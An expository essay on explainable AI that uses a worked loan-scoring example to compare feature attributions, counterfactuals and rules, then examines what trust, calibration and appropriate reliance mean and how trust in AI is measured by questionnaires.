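# Tailoring AI explanations to different users, and what this does for trust

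## What an AI explanation is, and the argument for fitting it to the user

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research and methods for making the outputs or workings of an AI system understandable to people. Early AI programs mostly drew logical inferences, and a program could print the steps that led to its conclusion. Machine-learning models instead build their own internal representations from data. In a large neural network, these consist of millions of interconnected numbers, and nobody can simply read a reason from them. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a black box. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) says that the most accurate methods are often the hardest to explain, a tension that motivated much of the field. But *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) notes that some scholars see only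 a marginal gain from black boxes over simpler models, and that models people can read directly are therefore preferred in many applications, for example in finance.

Several kinds of people want reasons from a bank or hospital that uses an opaque model, and they may want different ones. Reviews of the field, including one by Ali and colleagues, often conclude that a single explanation cannot serve everyone and that explanations should be fitted to their recipients. The hope is that people who understand a system will trust it (an attitude towards the system) and rely on it (act on its output) when they should. Whether fitting helps depends first on what kinds of explanation are available.

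### One refused loan, explained several ways

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the following formula, where income is in thousands and the debt ratio is a percentage:

score = 30 + 0.5 × income + 2 × years employed − 0.6 × debt ratio

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 45. One applicant has an income of 40, three years in work and a debt ratio of 30. The score is 30 + 20 + 6 − 18 = 38, so the lender refuses the loan. The average applicant, with an income of 44, five years in work and a debt ratio of 20, scores 50.

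*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) separates global explanations, which describe how a whole model behaves, from local ones, which concern a single output. The lender's formula is already a complete global explanation. A real lender's model would probably be too complicated to serve as its own explanation, so someone would have to apply an explanation method after training. Arya and colleagues call the resulting explanations post-hoc.

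The most common local method is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced a widely used version called SHAP. It starts from the model's average output and divides up the distance between that average and the output in question. For a linear formula like the lender's, and with the inputs treated as independent of each other, each share is simple to compute:

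attribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

| Input | Applicant | Average | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 44 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Years employed | 3 | 5 | 2 | −4 |
| Debt ratio (per cent) | 30 | 20 | −0.6 | −6 |

The shares add up to −12, which is exactly the gap between 50 and 38. Half of it comes from the debt ratio.

Attribution is harder when the effect of one input depends on another. For example, a lender might add 10 points only for applicants who have both a guarantor and a house. Compared with someone who has neither, such an applicant gains 10 points, which must be divided between the two inputs. The guarantor gets none of them if it comes first in the calculation, because there is no house yet, and all 10 if it comes second. SHAP averages over every possible order, so each input gets 5. An older method, LIME, varies the input,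 records the model's output for each variation, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the variations closest to the original. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's settings are rules of thumb, so its shares may not add up to the model's actual output.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the system to give another output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these for people affected by automated decisions, partly because they don't require explaining a model's internals. The applicant is 7 points short. A debt ratio of about 18.3 per cent would close the gap, since 7 ÷ 0.6 is roughly 11.7. So would an income of 54, or six and a half years in work, or two more years in work and a debt ratio of 25. Wachter and colleagues accept that there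 are usually many counterfactuals and that the smallest change is not always the most useful to report, because some things are easier to change than others.

Attributions and counterfactuals are easy to confuse, and here the confusion would hurt the applicant. An applicant who learns that the debt ratio lowered the score most might work to bring it down to the average of 20. That would add only 6 points, for a score of 44, and the lender would refuse again. The attribution was correct, but it measured the difference from the average applicant and didn't take the approval threshold into account.

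An explanation can also use examples. The lender might show that someone with an income of 42, five years in work and a debt ratio of 25 scored 46 and got the loan, but the reader has to work out which differences mattered. Or the explanation can be a rule, such as "applicants with an income under 50, less than four years in work and a debt ratio of 30 or more are refused". This rule holds for every applicant it covers, but it covers only some refusals. For example, it doesn't cover a refused applicant with an income of 60, no work history and a debt ratio of 50, who scores 30. Longo and colleagues list a version of this problem as unsolved, because researchers struggle to keep decision trees derived from a black box both small and accurate.

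### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. The loan figures are perfectly faithful because they come straight from the formula. An explanation of an opaque model is often an approximation, which can be clear and convincing but still wrong about the model.

An explanation can also be accurate but leave out what matters. Longo and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a 20-year-old as a young adult, with an attribution map that highlights the teeth. The map may correctly locate the relevant pixels, but it does not show whether the classifier responded to white teeth or to a smile, and the viewer is likely to assume one or the other without noticing.

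Faithfulness also ties an explanation to one particular model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared pairs of models that gave the same predictions, with 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4 per cent of the pairs, the two models' SHAP rankings of the inputs had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed. The disagreement was mainly between types, such as tree-based and linear models, because a linear model cannot represent interactions between inputs. In one illustration, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but prior convictions rank first in one explanation and age ranks first in the other. The 35.4 per cent may overstate the practical problem a little, because a rank correlation also drops when unimportant inputs swap places. Still, both explanations in such a pair can be faithful, and the person affected is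 given the one for whichever model the institution happened to choose.

### Four people and the same model

The lender's developer wants to know whether the model works. The formula helps, and so do attributions for many applicants, because faults show up in them. For example, if a data feed gives income as 40,000 when the model expects 40, the income attribution jumps from −2 to 19,978.

A loan officer has to decide whether to accept this refusal. The attributions show that half the shortfall comes from the debt ratio, so the officer might check whether the 30 per cent includes a loan that the applicant has since paid off. Arya and colleagues think an officer would also gain confidence from seeing similar past applicants and what the lender decided about them.

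Wachter and colleagues name three purposes an explanation can serve for the applicant: understanding the decision, contesting it, and finding out what to change. The counterfactuals serve the last purpose best. They also help the applicant contest the decision if the applicant can show that the true debt ratio is 18.

A regulator cares about the pattern over all applicants, and can learn little about it from one person's attributions but more from the weights. Seventeen more years in work add 34 points, as much as 68,000 of extra income, so a regulator might well ask whether the lender is in effect penalising the young.

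European law now affects what explanation the applicant gets. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's highest court has since read the regulation more generously, in a case where a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, people in this position are entitled to learn which of their personal data the assessment used and how. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to state how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, so sending the applicant only the formula that best serves the developer would probably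 not meet the legal requirement.

### How the field came to think about users

Much of the early push came from the US military. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran an explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. Its stated goal was to help end users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The intended user was someone who depends on a system's output but didn't build it, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of its recommendations to pursue.

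Eleven teams worked on models and interfaces, and another worked on the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha insist that software alone cannot score how effective an explanation is, and that researchers have to run experiments with people. The plan was to compare users who got full explanations, partial explanations or none, as well as users of a standard system that could not explain itself, and to measure their satisfaction, their mental model of the system, their performance and whether they trusted it appropriately. In the DARPA slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek puts the total at about 12,700 participants. Turek also divides the audience into developers, who use explanations to refine a system; end users, who need help with decisions; and policymakers or regulators, who need to see that decision patterns are defensible.

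Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, concluded from their experience that explanations "need to be highly tailored to their scenario". This means fitting explanations to the task and setting, but not necessarily to the user, since two people in the same scenario could get the same explanation. The team also found that people form wildly wrong mental models of AI systems and hold on to them, which suggests that an explanation competes with beliefs users already have.

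The theoretical case for tailoring explanations came largely from the computer scientist Tim Miller. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he complained that most researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and he surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Three of the findings matter most for tailoring.

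Explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil. In Miller's example, a person asks why a program labelled an image as a spider and not a beetle, and the number of legs is a good answer because spiders have eight and beetles have six. A different foil can require a different answer. Compared with the average applicant, the debt ratio is the main reason for the low loan score. Suppose the applicant instead wants to know why they scored lower than a colleague with an income of 56, five years in work and a debt ratio of 20, who scored 56. Income accounts for 8 points of that difference, years in work for 4 and debt for 6, so income is now the main reason.

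Explanations are also selective. People rarely expect the full set of causes, and they choose one or two in a somewhat biased way. Explanations are social too, because explainers fit what they say to what they think the other person already believes. A loan officer who knows that an applicant has never heard of a debt ratio would not start with it.

Miller's evidence is mostly about people explaining things to other people, so applying it to AI systems needs separate support. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) also cites a philosophical doubt from Ruben, who suggested that even if causal explanations are always contrastive, traditional theories can account for them, so the contrastive turn is unnecessary.

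In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) gave laypeople written scenarios, such as a refused loan, with six styles of explanation. Some styles were contrastive, comparing the person with other people, with their own past or with a hypothetical version of themselves. Another listed all the causes. The contrastive styles were not the most preferred or the most understandable overall, and what people valued varied with the person and the situation. These results count against using contrastive explanations for everyone and mildly support tailoring. But the participants were rating explanations of imagined decisions, and the explanations people prefer may not lead to better judgments.

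### What "user-centric" can mean

Writers on explainable AI use "user-centric", "tailored" and "personalised" loosely, and evidence for one can easily end up as support for another.

A user-centric explanation has content or form that suits the needs of the people who will use it. For example, a lender could interview refused applicants, learn that nearly all of them want to know what to change, and put counterfactuals in every refusal letter. These explanations would be user-centric even though every applicant would get the same kind, with only the numbers varying with each applicant's finances.

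Tailoring means giving different groups or individuals different explanations of the same system. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a follow-up to the work of Arya and colleagues at IBM, describes a web demonstration that tailors by group, giving data scientists, loan officers and bank customers each a different kind of explanation of the same credit model.

Personalisation means using data about one person to tailor an explanation to them. The lender might see from an applicant's file that their salary is fixed for years, and leave out any counterfactual about income. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a more ambitious form for systems that make plans. The system uses an estimate of what the user believes about it, and gives the least information needed to correct that belief.

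With user-chosen detail, by contrast, the system makes no guess about the person. Everyone gets the same letter, and anyone who wants the attributions or the formula can open them. *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining* (Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani, 2021) defends something like this. It argues that a fixed explanation of a complex system will lack what some users need if it is short, and will make users hunt through masses of irrelevant material if it contains everything. It proposes a single tool that lets people explore the same explanatory information along their own paths.

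A team can find out whether any of these designs works by testing it with users. It can test a uniform explanation on thousands of people, or release a personalised one that no user has tried.

### The argument in five premises

The case for tailoring needs more than the observation that people differ. Spelled out, it runs:

1. People need different things from explanations.
2. The same explanation works differently for different people.
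3. Designers can know the relevant differences in advance.
4. An explanation fitted to those differences improves understanding or appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.
5. The fitted explanation stays faithful and does no new harm.

The loan case makes it plausible that people have different needs, at least when their roles differ. But the case is imagined, as is the bank example that Arya and colleagues use to make the same point, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Different needs also don't require different explanations. A single page could hold the formula, the attributions and two counterfactuals, and leave each reader to find the relevant part. That stops working once the system is complicated enough, which is when the dilemma that Sovrano and colleagues describe becomes a problem.

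Tailoring is worthwhile only when the best explanation for one group is not the best for another, and a study that tests a single explanation cannot show that. If counterfactuals raise the share of correct judgments from 50 to 70 per cent among novices and from 70 to 90 among specialists, they help both groups equally, even though specialists score higher. If specialists instead gain only 5 points, there is an interaction effect, which means that the explanation changes the result more for one group than for the other. Even then, the lender should give counterfactuals to both groups unless another explanation would help the specialists more.

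It is easy to know users' roles in advance, since a lender can tell an applicant from a loan officer, but much harder to know what a particular person wants at a particular moment. Sovrano and colleagues argue that the user, not the system, generally knows what an explanation is for, and that this often becomes clear only while the user is working on the task. If they are right, the first premise supports letting users choose the level of detail, because personalisation has to guess what they could have indicated themselves.

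A study of whether tailoring improves explanations should compare a tailored explanation with the best single explanation that everyone could have had, ideally with the option to ask for more. Doing better than no explanation is very weak evidence that tailoring helps. The study should measure what people understand or do, since satisfaction can rise without either improving.

Fitting an explanation to a user involves leaving things out, which can make it less faithful. A lender could decide that applicants take a refusal better when the letter mentions income, and mention only income. That would be true, but income accounts for only 2 of the 12 points, so the lender would be hiding the main reason. Personalisation also requires the lender to collect and use data about how people think or react, which applicants may not have expected to hand over. And if two applicants with identical finances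 compared their letters and found different reasons, they might reasonably wonder which one the lender meant.

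## What trust in AI means

Tailored explanations are supposed to help people trust AI systems when they should. But researchers have used "trust" to mean a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour, so a finding about one can easily be mistaken for a finding about another. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) explain that beliefs about a system shape people's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes what they intend to do, and circumstances affect whether they do it. Lee and See define trust as the attitude, an expectation that the system will serve people's goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose.

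A loan officer who has already worked out that an applicant can't afford the loan doesn't need to trust a model that gives the same answer. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add that trust requires people to see the risk themselves, so they must think the bad outcome is both unwelcome and possible. An officer who trusts the model is therefore trusting it not to approve a borrower who will default, while an applicant is trusting the same model not to cause an undeserved refusal or a higher interest rate.

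### Telling the terms apart

A system is trustworthy if its properties make it deserve trust. An officer might trust an inaccurate scoring model because its screens look professional. Jacovi and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a well-funded project tends to produce both a good interface and a good model, but the interface doesn't make the predictions more accurate. They cite a medical study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising the doctors' accuracy. People also distrust systems that deserve trust, for example when officers ignore a good model because the previous one was bad.

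Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. A loan officer may think the model is poor but work for a lender that forbids overruling it. The lender's records would show perfect agreement between officer and model, which would be a very misleading measure of trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, made the same point about colleagues, who may cooperate without trusting each other because a manager would punish bad behaviour or because they have no alternative. People can also trust a system without relying on it. An officer who trusts the model might still go through the file by hand when the loan is very large.

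Jacovi and colleagues reserve "distrust" for people who believe that a system may act against their interests and therefore refuse to depend on it. A new officer who knows nothing about the model neither trusts nor distrusts it. An officer who knows that the model misjudges self-employed applicants, and ignores its scores for them, distrusts it and is right to. Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that falls short of what a system can do, which makes distrust a mistake by definition. "Undertrust" is a better name for that shortfall, because distrust can be justified.

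Acceptance is agreement that a system should have its role. An officer might trust the scores and still think a person should decide who gets a mortgage. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue that even if an AI could teach and grade as well as human teachers, it wouldn't follow that schools should replace teachers with it. They also warn policymakers not to treat the use of AI as evidence that the public trusts or accepts it.

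### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Much of the psychology of trust in AI builds on the model that Mayer and colleagues developed for people at work. They define trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party because they expect that party to do something important, whether or not they can monitor or control it. This definition treats trust as closer to an intention than Lee and See's does, but both require the person to have something to lose.

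In the model, trust depends on three perceived qualities of the other party. Ability is competence in a particular area. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, aside from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the person finds acceptable. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which is their only basis for trust before they learn anything about the other party.

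Lacking any one of these qualities can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues describe a would-be mentor who is skilled and honest but has no particular attachment to an employee. The employee might hesitate to admit mistakes to that mentor. They also insist that being predictable isn't enough. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but people become less willing to bring it.

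This matters for explanations because one piece of information can raise one part of trust and lower another. A young applicant who learns how much weight the lender's formula gives to years in work might decide that the lender predicts defaults well but treats young people unfairly. Feature attributions are weak evidence of benevolence, since they show how a score came about but not whose interests the lender considered when setting the threshold. A counterfactual that helps the applicant get approved next time is at least a sign that the lender wants the applicant to apply again.

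### Calibration

Lee and See adapted these qualities to machines: performance (how competently the automation serves the user's goals), process (whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (whether it seems meant to benefit the user). They were worried about accidents like that of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See's remedy was calibration, which means matching how much people trust a system to what it can do.

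Trust should match a model's capability for each kind of case, not only on average. Suppose the lender's model is right for 95 per cent of salaried applicants and 60 per cent of self-employed ones, and five in seven applicants are salaried. An officer who expects it to be right 85 per cent of the time for both groups has the average right, but trusts the model too little with salaried applicants and far too much with the self-employed. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. They also want trust to be specific to a function, so that an officer could trust the model's estimate of income but not its fraud warnings.

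An explanation could therefore help the officer a lot without changing how much they trust the model overall. If it showed that the model handles irregular income badly, the officer might trust the model less with self-employed applicants and more with everyone else. A questionnaire that measured only general trust could miss this improvement.

Lee and See also argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully. An incomplete explanation of such a system can be useful, but people will still need trust for whatever it leaves out.

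Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, found that researchers use "calibrated trust" to mean different things, including an accurate judgment of a system's trustworthiness, a match between trust and some characteristic such as accuracy, and accepting correct outputs while rejecting incorrect ones. They doubt that the second meaning makes sense, because it is unclear how much trust would match, say, 85 per cent accuracy. The third describes appropriate reliance, which is a behaviour with a clearer standard. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, likewise found no single definition of appropriate trust in the literature.

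### Trust that a contract will hold

Jacovi and colleagues ask what exactly a person trusts a system to do. They call the answer a contract, which can be explicit or implicit. One contract might be that the model's scores are accurate, another that it doesn't discriminate by race, and a third that it keeps personal data private. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfill that contract. People can trust the same model on one contract and distrust it on another.

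They illustrate this with a model that is right for 90 per cent of salaried applicants and 10 per cent of self-employed ones. If the two groups are the same size, the model is right half the time overall, no better than a coin toss. But if an explanation reveals the pattern, the officer can trust the model with salaried applicants and ignore its output (or even reverse it) for the self-employed. The model is no more accurate, but the officer can now anticipate when it will be right.

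Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers could test this by measuring how much people trust the model, making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. If trust doesn't change, something else was causing it. Trust in a good model can also be unwarranted. The officer who trusts the model because its screens look professional may be right to trust it today, but wouldn't notice if it got worse.

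Explanations can produce warranted trust only if the person understands how the system really reasoned, which requires a faithful explanation, and that reasoning matches the person's own idea of good reasoning. A loan officer can compare the model's weights with their own ideas about what makes a borrower safe. Someone with no such ideas can't gain this kind of trust, however simple the explanation is. Jacovi and colleagues' alternative is trust based on outside evidence, such as test results, performance in use or an expert's judgment. A record of how often the lender's refusals turned out to be mistaken might therefore help some applicants more than a simpler explanation would.

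One weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose the contract. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that fairness has several formal measures, each covering only one aspect of it, and that no system can satisfy them all. A lender could pick the measure its model already meets and call the model trustworthy. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, examined 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and concluded that trustworthiness is contested and shaped by whoever has the power to define it.

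### Evidence, feelings and cues

Psychologists sometimes distinguish cognitive trust, which rests on evidence of what someone or something can do, from affective trust, which rests on an emotional response. *The Architecture of AI-Trust* (Banczyk and Dibbern, 2026), a review of 57 studies, also lists moral, institutional and transitive bases of trust. Explanations are usually meant to supply evidence, but their wording can also affect how people feel. Lee and See describe research in which computers that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant people, while "Perhaps you should do this" tended to appeal to submissive ones. Tailoring the wording in this way might well make people like a system more, but it gives them no evidence that the advice is good.

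Schlicker and colleagues offer the most detailed account of how people judge a system's trustworthiness. Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, so people infer it from cues such as accuracy figures, errors, a company logo, the look of the interface, a colleague's opinion, or an explanation. For the judgment to be accurate, the cues have to be available and relevant to the system's real qualities, and the person has to notice them and give them the right weight.

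An explanation of a loan decision can fail at any of these points. It might list inputs that the model didn't use, and so be irrelevant. The lender might not provide an explanation. The loan officer might miss an explanation behind a small link, or might see it and take a long list of reasons as a sign of accuracy. Tailoring can plausibly help officers notice and interpret an explanation, but it can't make up for one that is irrelevant to how the model works.

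Schlicker and colleagues also treat trustworthiness as relative to a person's standards. In their medical example, a novice might reasonably consider a diagnostic system trustworthy at 85 per cent accuracy, while an expert who already does better alone might require 95 per cent. The system can also perform differently for different people. If it recognises melanoma with 95 per cent accuracy on light skin and 80 per cent on dark skin, and two patients both require 90 per cent, the one with light skin should consider it trustworthy and the one with dark skin should not. These differences are a good reason to give people different information, as long as it concerns the qualities they care about. They also mean that labels such as "trustworthy AI" can mislead, because people may assume that the certifier's standards were the same as their own.

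A person can weigh all the available cues sensibly and still be wrong. If the lender never told the officer about the errors with self-employed applicants, the officer's trust may be justified by everything on the screen and still be too high. In such cases, Schlicker and colleagues suggest providing better cues rather than blaming the user.

### Trust as something people infer

Everett and colleagues argue that trust in AI is inferred, multidimensional, dynamic and contextual. Developers can build a safe and accurate system, but they can't program trust into it, because trust depends on the impressions people form, often automatically and from very little information. The evidence is mixed on whether clearly explaining how a system works increases trust.

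Trust is multidimensional because people care about a system's morality as well as its performance. Autonomous weapons might be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust them, largely because they see them as less moral. Trust is also dynamic. It drops quickly when people see an algorithm make mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy. Finally, trust depends on context, including what people stand to gain. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people are less likely to see an AI as unjust when its unfair decision benefits them. An approved loan applicant and a refused one could therefore view the lender very differently, even after reading equally good explanations.

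The review also describes gaps between how much people say they trust AI and how they behave. In one preprint, people from several cultures reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but they changed their judgments about as much after advice from either.

Everett and colleagues present their principles as a framework rather than firm rules, and some of the supporting studies are preprints. They also acknowledge that much of the research measured attitudes only once and that findings about older systems may not hold for current ones. Still, it seems right that one can't answer whether explanations increase trust in AI without specifying whose trust, in which system, and for what purpose.

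### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think that people cannot trust AI at all, and one critic calls the idea "conceptual nonsense". According to Everett and colleagues, the standard argument is that real trust is a relationship between people and requires that the trusted party can be moved by goodwill or respond to commitments. On this view, AI systems have no such motives, so people can only rely on them, as they rely on a chair.

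Jacovi and colleagues draw on the philosopher Annette Baier to explain the distinction between trust and reliance through betrayal. People may feel betrayed when a friend lets them down, but not when a stool collapses, because they never thought the stool had intentions. Reliance here means an attitude towards objects, not just acting on an output. Even Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust applies only to a party that the person perceives as acting with a will of its own.

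One reply is that this definition requires only the perception. Jacovi and colleagues argue that people attribute intentions to AI systems even though the systems are tools, so a concept meant for stools doesn't describe how people relate to them. Everett and colleagues similarly separate the question of whether AI can take part in a relationship of trust from whether people treat it as if it could. They cite a preprint in which participants thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is decent evidence about how people think and talk, but it doesn't show that AI systems have the intentions or goodwill people attribute to them.

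For research on explanations, a better reply is that trust in Lee and See's sense doesn't require goodwill. A loan officer can expect a model to help avoid defaults, be uncertain whether it will, and stand to lose if it doesn't. Calling this "reliance under risk" instead wouldn't change the questions about calibration.

The objection still has some force when it comes to responsibility. If an officer says that "the system" refused the loan, the applicant may forget that people chose the model and its threshold. Everett and colleagues report that people in simulated flight tasks made more errors with AI recommendations than without them, and that people in a simulated drone strike felt less responsible when an AI assisted them. Jacovi and colleagues would class the applicant's trust in the lender's staff as trust between people, not trust in AI. An applicant who wants to know whether anyone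 will correct a mistake needs to judge the lender, because even the best explanation of the model won't show this.

### Persuading people and equipping them

An explanation can push people towards trusting an AI system or help them decide whether to trust it. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) proposes conditions for a good trustworthiness cue that help distinguish the two. The cue should reflect real qualities of the system, and people's judgments of those qualities should change consistently with them. A fluent explanation that sounds equally confident about every loan decision doesn't meet these conditions, because it is just as reassuring when the model is wrong.

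Persuasion can still look like a success when the model is usually right. Suppose the lender's model is right about 80 of every 100 applications, and an officer who can't tell when it is wrong follows it 70 per cent of the time. The officer makes 62 correct decisions, 56 by following the model when it is right and 6 by overruling it when it is wrong. If a persuasive explanation raises the rate to 90 per cent, whether the model is right or wrong, the total rises to 74, so more trust seems to have helped. But if the economy changes and the model is right about only 40 of every 100 applications, the persuaded officer makes 42 correct decisions, compared with 46 for the unpersuaded one.

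Now suppose that a different explanation helps the officer spot errors. With the original model, the officer follows 76 of the 80 correct outputs and overrules 16 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 92 correct decisions. This officer follows the model 80 times, ten fewer than the persuaded officer, but does much better.

More trust is therefore not a good result in itself. Explainable AI usually aims to increase trust, but Jacovi and colleagues widen that aim to include making systems more trustworthy, increasing trust in systems that deserve it and increasing distrust in those that don't. An explanation also succeeds when it leads officers to stop using a bad model.

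It also follows that "explanations build trust" and "explanations make AI trustworthy" are different claims. The first is about people and the second is about the system, and an attribution attached to a loan score doesn't make the score more accurate. As a 2023 version of the review by Mehrotra and colleagues points out, a user's ability to judge a system can at best improve how that person uses it. Explanations can lead to a better system if someone acts on them, as when a developer notices a faulty income feed and repairs it. Jacovi and colleagues go further, and think that revealing how a model reasons can itself make it more trustworthy, but only for a contract that the explanation helps to fulfil, such as letting officers foresee its errors. If the lender only made the tone of its refusal letters warmer, applicants might trust the model more even though it hadn't changed.

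## How trust and reliance are measured

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people questions and reliance by recording what they do, but many studies don't separate the two. The review *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* describes studies that measure trust with a single question, such as whether participants trust a system to assess the fat content of food. Other studies use the percentage of recommendations that participants agree with, or ask about several beliefs, such as whether the system is competent and benevolent. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers, also found that both questionnaires and agreement rates were used to measure trust. A loan officer who dislikes the lender's model but agrees with nine in ten of its scores could therefore count as distrustful in one study and trusting in another.

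### What the questionnaires ask

The most common questionnaire comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury, who published it in 2000 for automated systems in general. They grouped words that people associate with trust in machines and turned the groups into twelve statements, each rated from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are positive, such as "I can trust the system", and five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The original scoring reverses the answers to the negative statements and averages all twelve.

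Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, recommended a shorter scale for research on explanations. Its eight statements are about whether the person

- is confident in the tool and feels that it works well
- finds its outputs very predictable
- can count on it to be correct all the time
- feels safe relying on it for the right answers
- finds it quick
- is wary of it
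- thinks it can do the task better than a novice
- likes using it for decisions.

Some of these items are poor measures of trust. A model can be quick but useless, so rating it as quick does not show trust in it. An officer who knows that the lender's model is right 80 per cent of the time should disagree that it is correct all the time, which lowers the officer's score even though their trust is well calibrated.

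Hoffman and colleagues took most of the items from earlier scales and argued that the new scale must be reliable because it overlaps with scales that had tested well. The overlap is a reason to expect reliability, but it doesn't replace testing these eight items together. They designed the scale for people who have used a system for a while, not for people who have just read an explanation without using the system. They advised researchers to measure trust repeatedly, because every scale they reviewed treated trust as a fixed state to record at the end.

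Researchers often reword these scales too. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that more than half of publications change the items, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Such changes can affect people's answers, and researchers rarely check whether the reworded scale still measures the same thing.

### Do the scores respond to the right things?

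*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), a validation study by researchers at two universities and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested whether the scale by Jian and colleagues measures what it should. In the first of four studies, 270 people in the United States each read about a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. The system performed well in some versions of the story and badly in others. Trust scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the systems that performed well, a very large difference. A second study varied the system's integrity instead and found similarly large effects.

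People with higher trust scores also said they were more likely to use the system. Statistical models that included trust scores explained over 70 per cent of the variation in these intentions. This was a fairly easy test, because participants rated their trust in an imaginary system and, in the same sitting, said whether they would follow its recommendations. The questions are similar in meaning, and someone who wants to seem consistent will give matching answers. The researchers did not measure behaviour, and they acknowledge that it can differ from intentions.

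They also produced a three-item version, which measures whether people are confident in the AI assistant, find it reliable and can trust it. It is short enough to use repeatedly during a task, as Hoffman and colleagues wanted. None of the three items mentions integrity, yet scores still fell when the assistant behaved with less integrity. The short form can therefore detect a drop in trust but not identify its cause. For example, the score might fall by the same amount whether an explanation revealed that the lender's model was unfair or that it was inaccurate.

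The components of trust are hard to measure separately, even with longer scales. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an eleven-item scale based on Mayer and colleagues' three qualities: ability, benevolence and integrity. The estimated correlation between benevolence and integrity was 0.966, so the researchers merged them. People rating an AI system on a questionnaire may be giving one overall impression of its character, even though they can tell kindness from honesty in principle.

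### Trust and distrust

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because the two had a correlation of about −0.95 in their data. Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people, who each watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One of the two systems behaved well and the other failed. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot claimed, among other things, that the sky is brown.

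The researchers then used factor analysis to work out how many underlying quantities would explain the pattern of answers. A single quantity fitted the answers badly. Separate quantities for trust and distrust fitted better, though one of the usual measures of fit was still outside the recommended range. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, which is strong but well short of −0.95. Positive feelings were also more strongly correlated with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17).

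Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise against combining all twelve items. A new loan officer who knows nothing about the model might answer "not at all" to everything, including the statement that the system is deceptive. The seven positive items would score 1 each and the five negative ones, once reversed, 7 each, for an average of 3.5. An experienced officer who trusts the model with salaried applicants but is very suspicious of it with self-employed ones might average 5 on the positive items and 6.6 on the negative ones before reversal. This officer's combined score is also 3.5, so the score doesn't distinguish someone with no opinion from someone with two strong and possibly well-founded ones.

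In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) point out that lowering people's trust reduces overreliance (following the system when it is wrong), but only by making them rely on the system less in general. To rely on it appropriately, people need to notice reasons not to follow it in a particular case. Visser and colleagues think a healthy distrust, in which people use a system while watching for its errors, might help them do this.

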